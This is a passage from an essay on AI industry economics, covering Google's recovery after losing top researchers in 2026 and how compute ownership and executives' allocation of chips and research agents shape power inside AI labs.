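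Google's recovery in 2026 suggests that an owner of compute can survive losing its star researchers. That summer it lost Shazeer, and then Hassabis as head of DeepMind. Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* announced that Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, was also leaving, to start a company with another of its most senior engineers. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from the lab in London to Google's headquarters in California. Albergotti (2026), in *Google doesn't need the LLM crown*, thought Google might never lead in language models again. By late November, Google's new models were competing with the best. Alphabet expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects that year. But Google kept thousands of other researchers, so its recovery doesn't show that an owner could recover if nearly everyone left, as almost happened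 at OpenAI.

Long contracts bind the companies that own the chips to supply Anthropic and OpenAI, so those companies don't get all of the gain. Inside a lab, the executives who divide up the compute gain the most, because they decide which teams get AI agents to do research as well as chips for experiments. When OpenAI's management turned down a safety team's requests for compute in 2024, the team could still do its own work, but a team that relies on agents for most of its work would lose much of its labour too.
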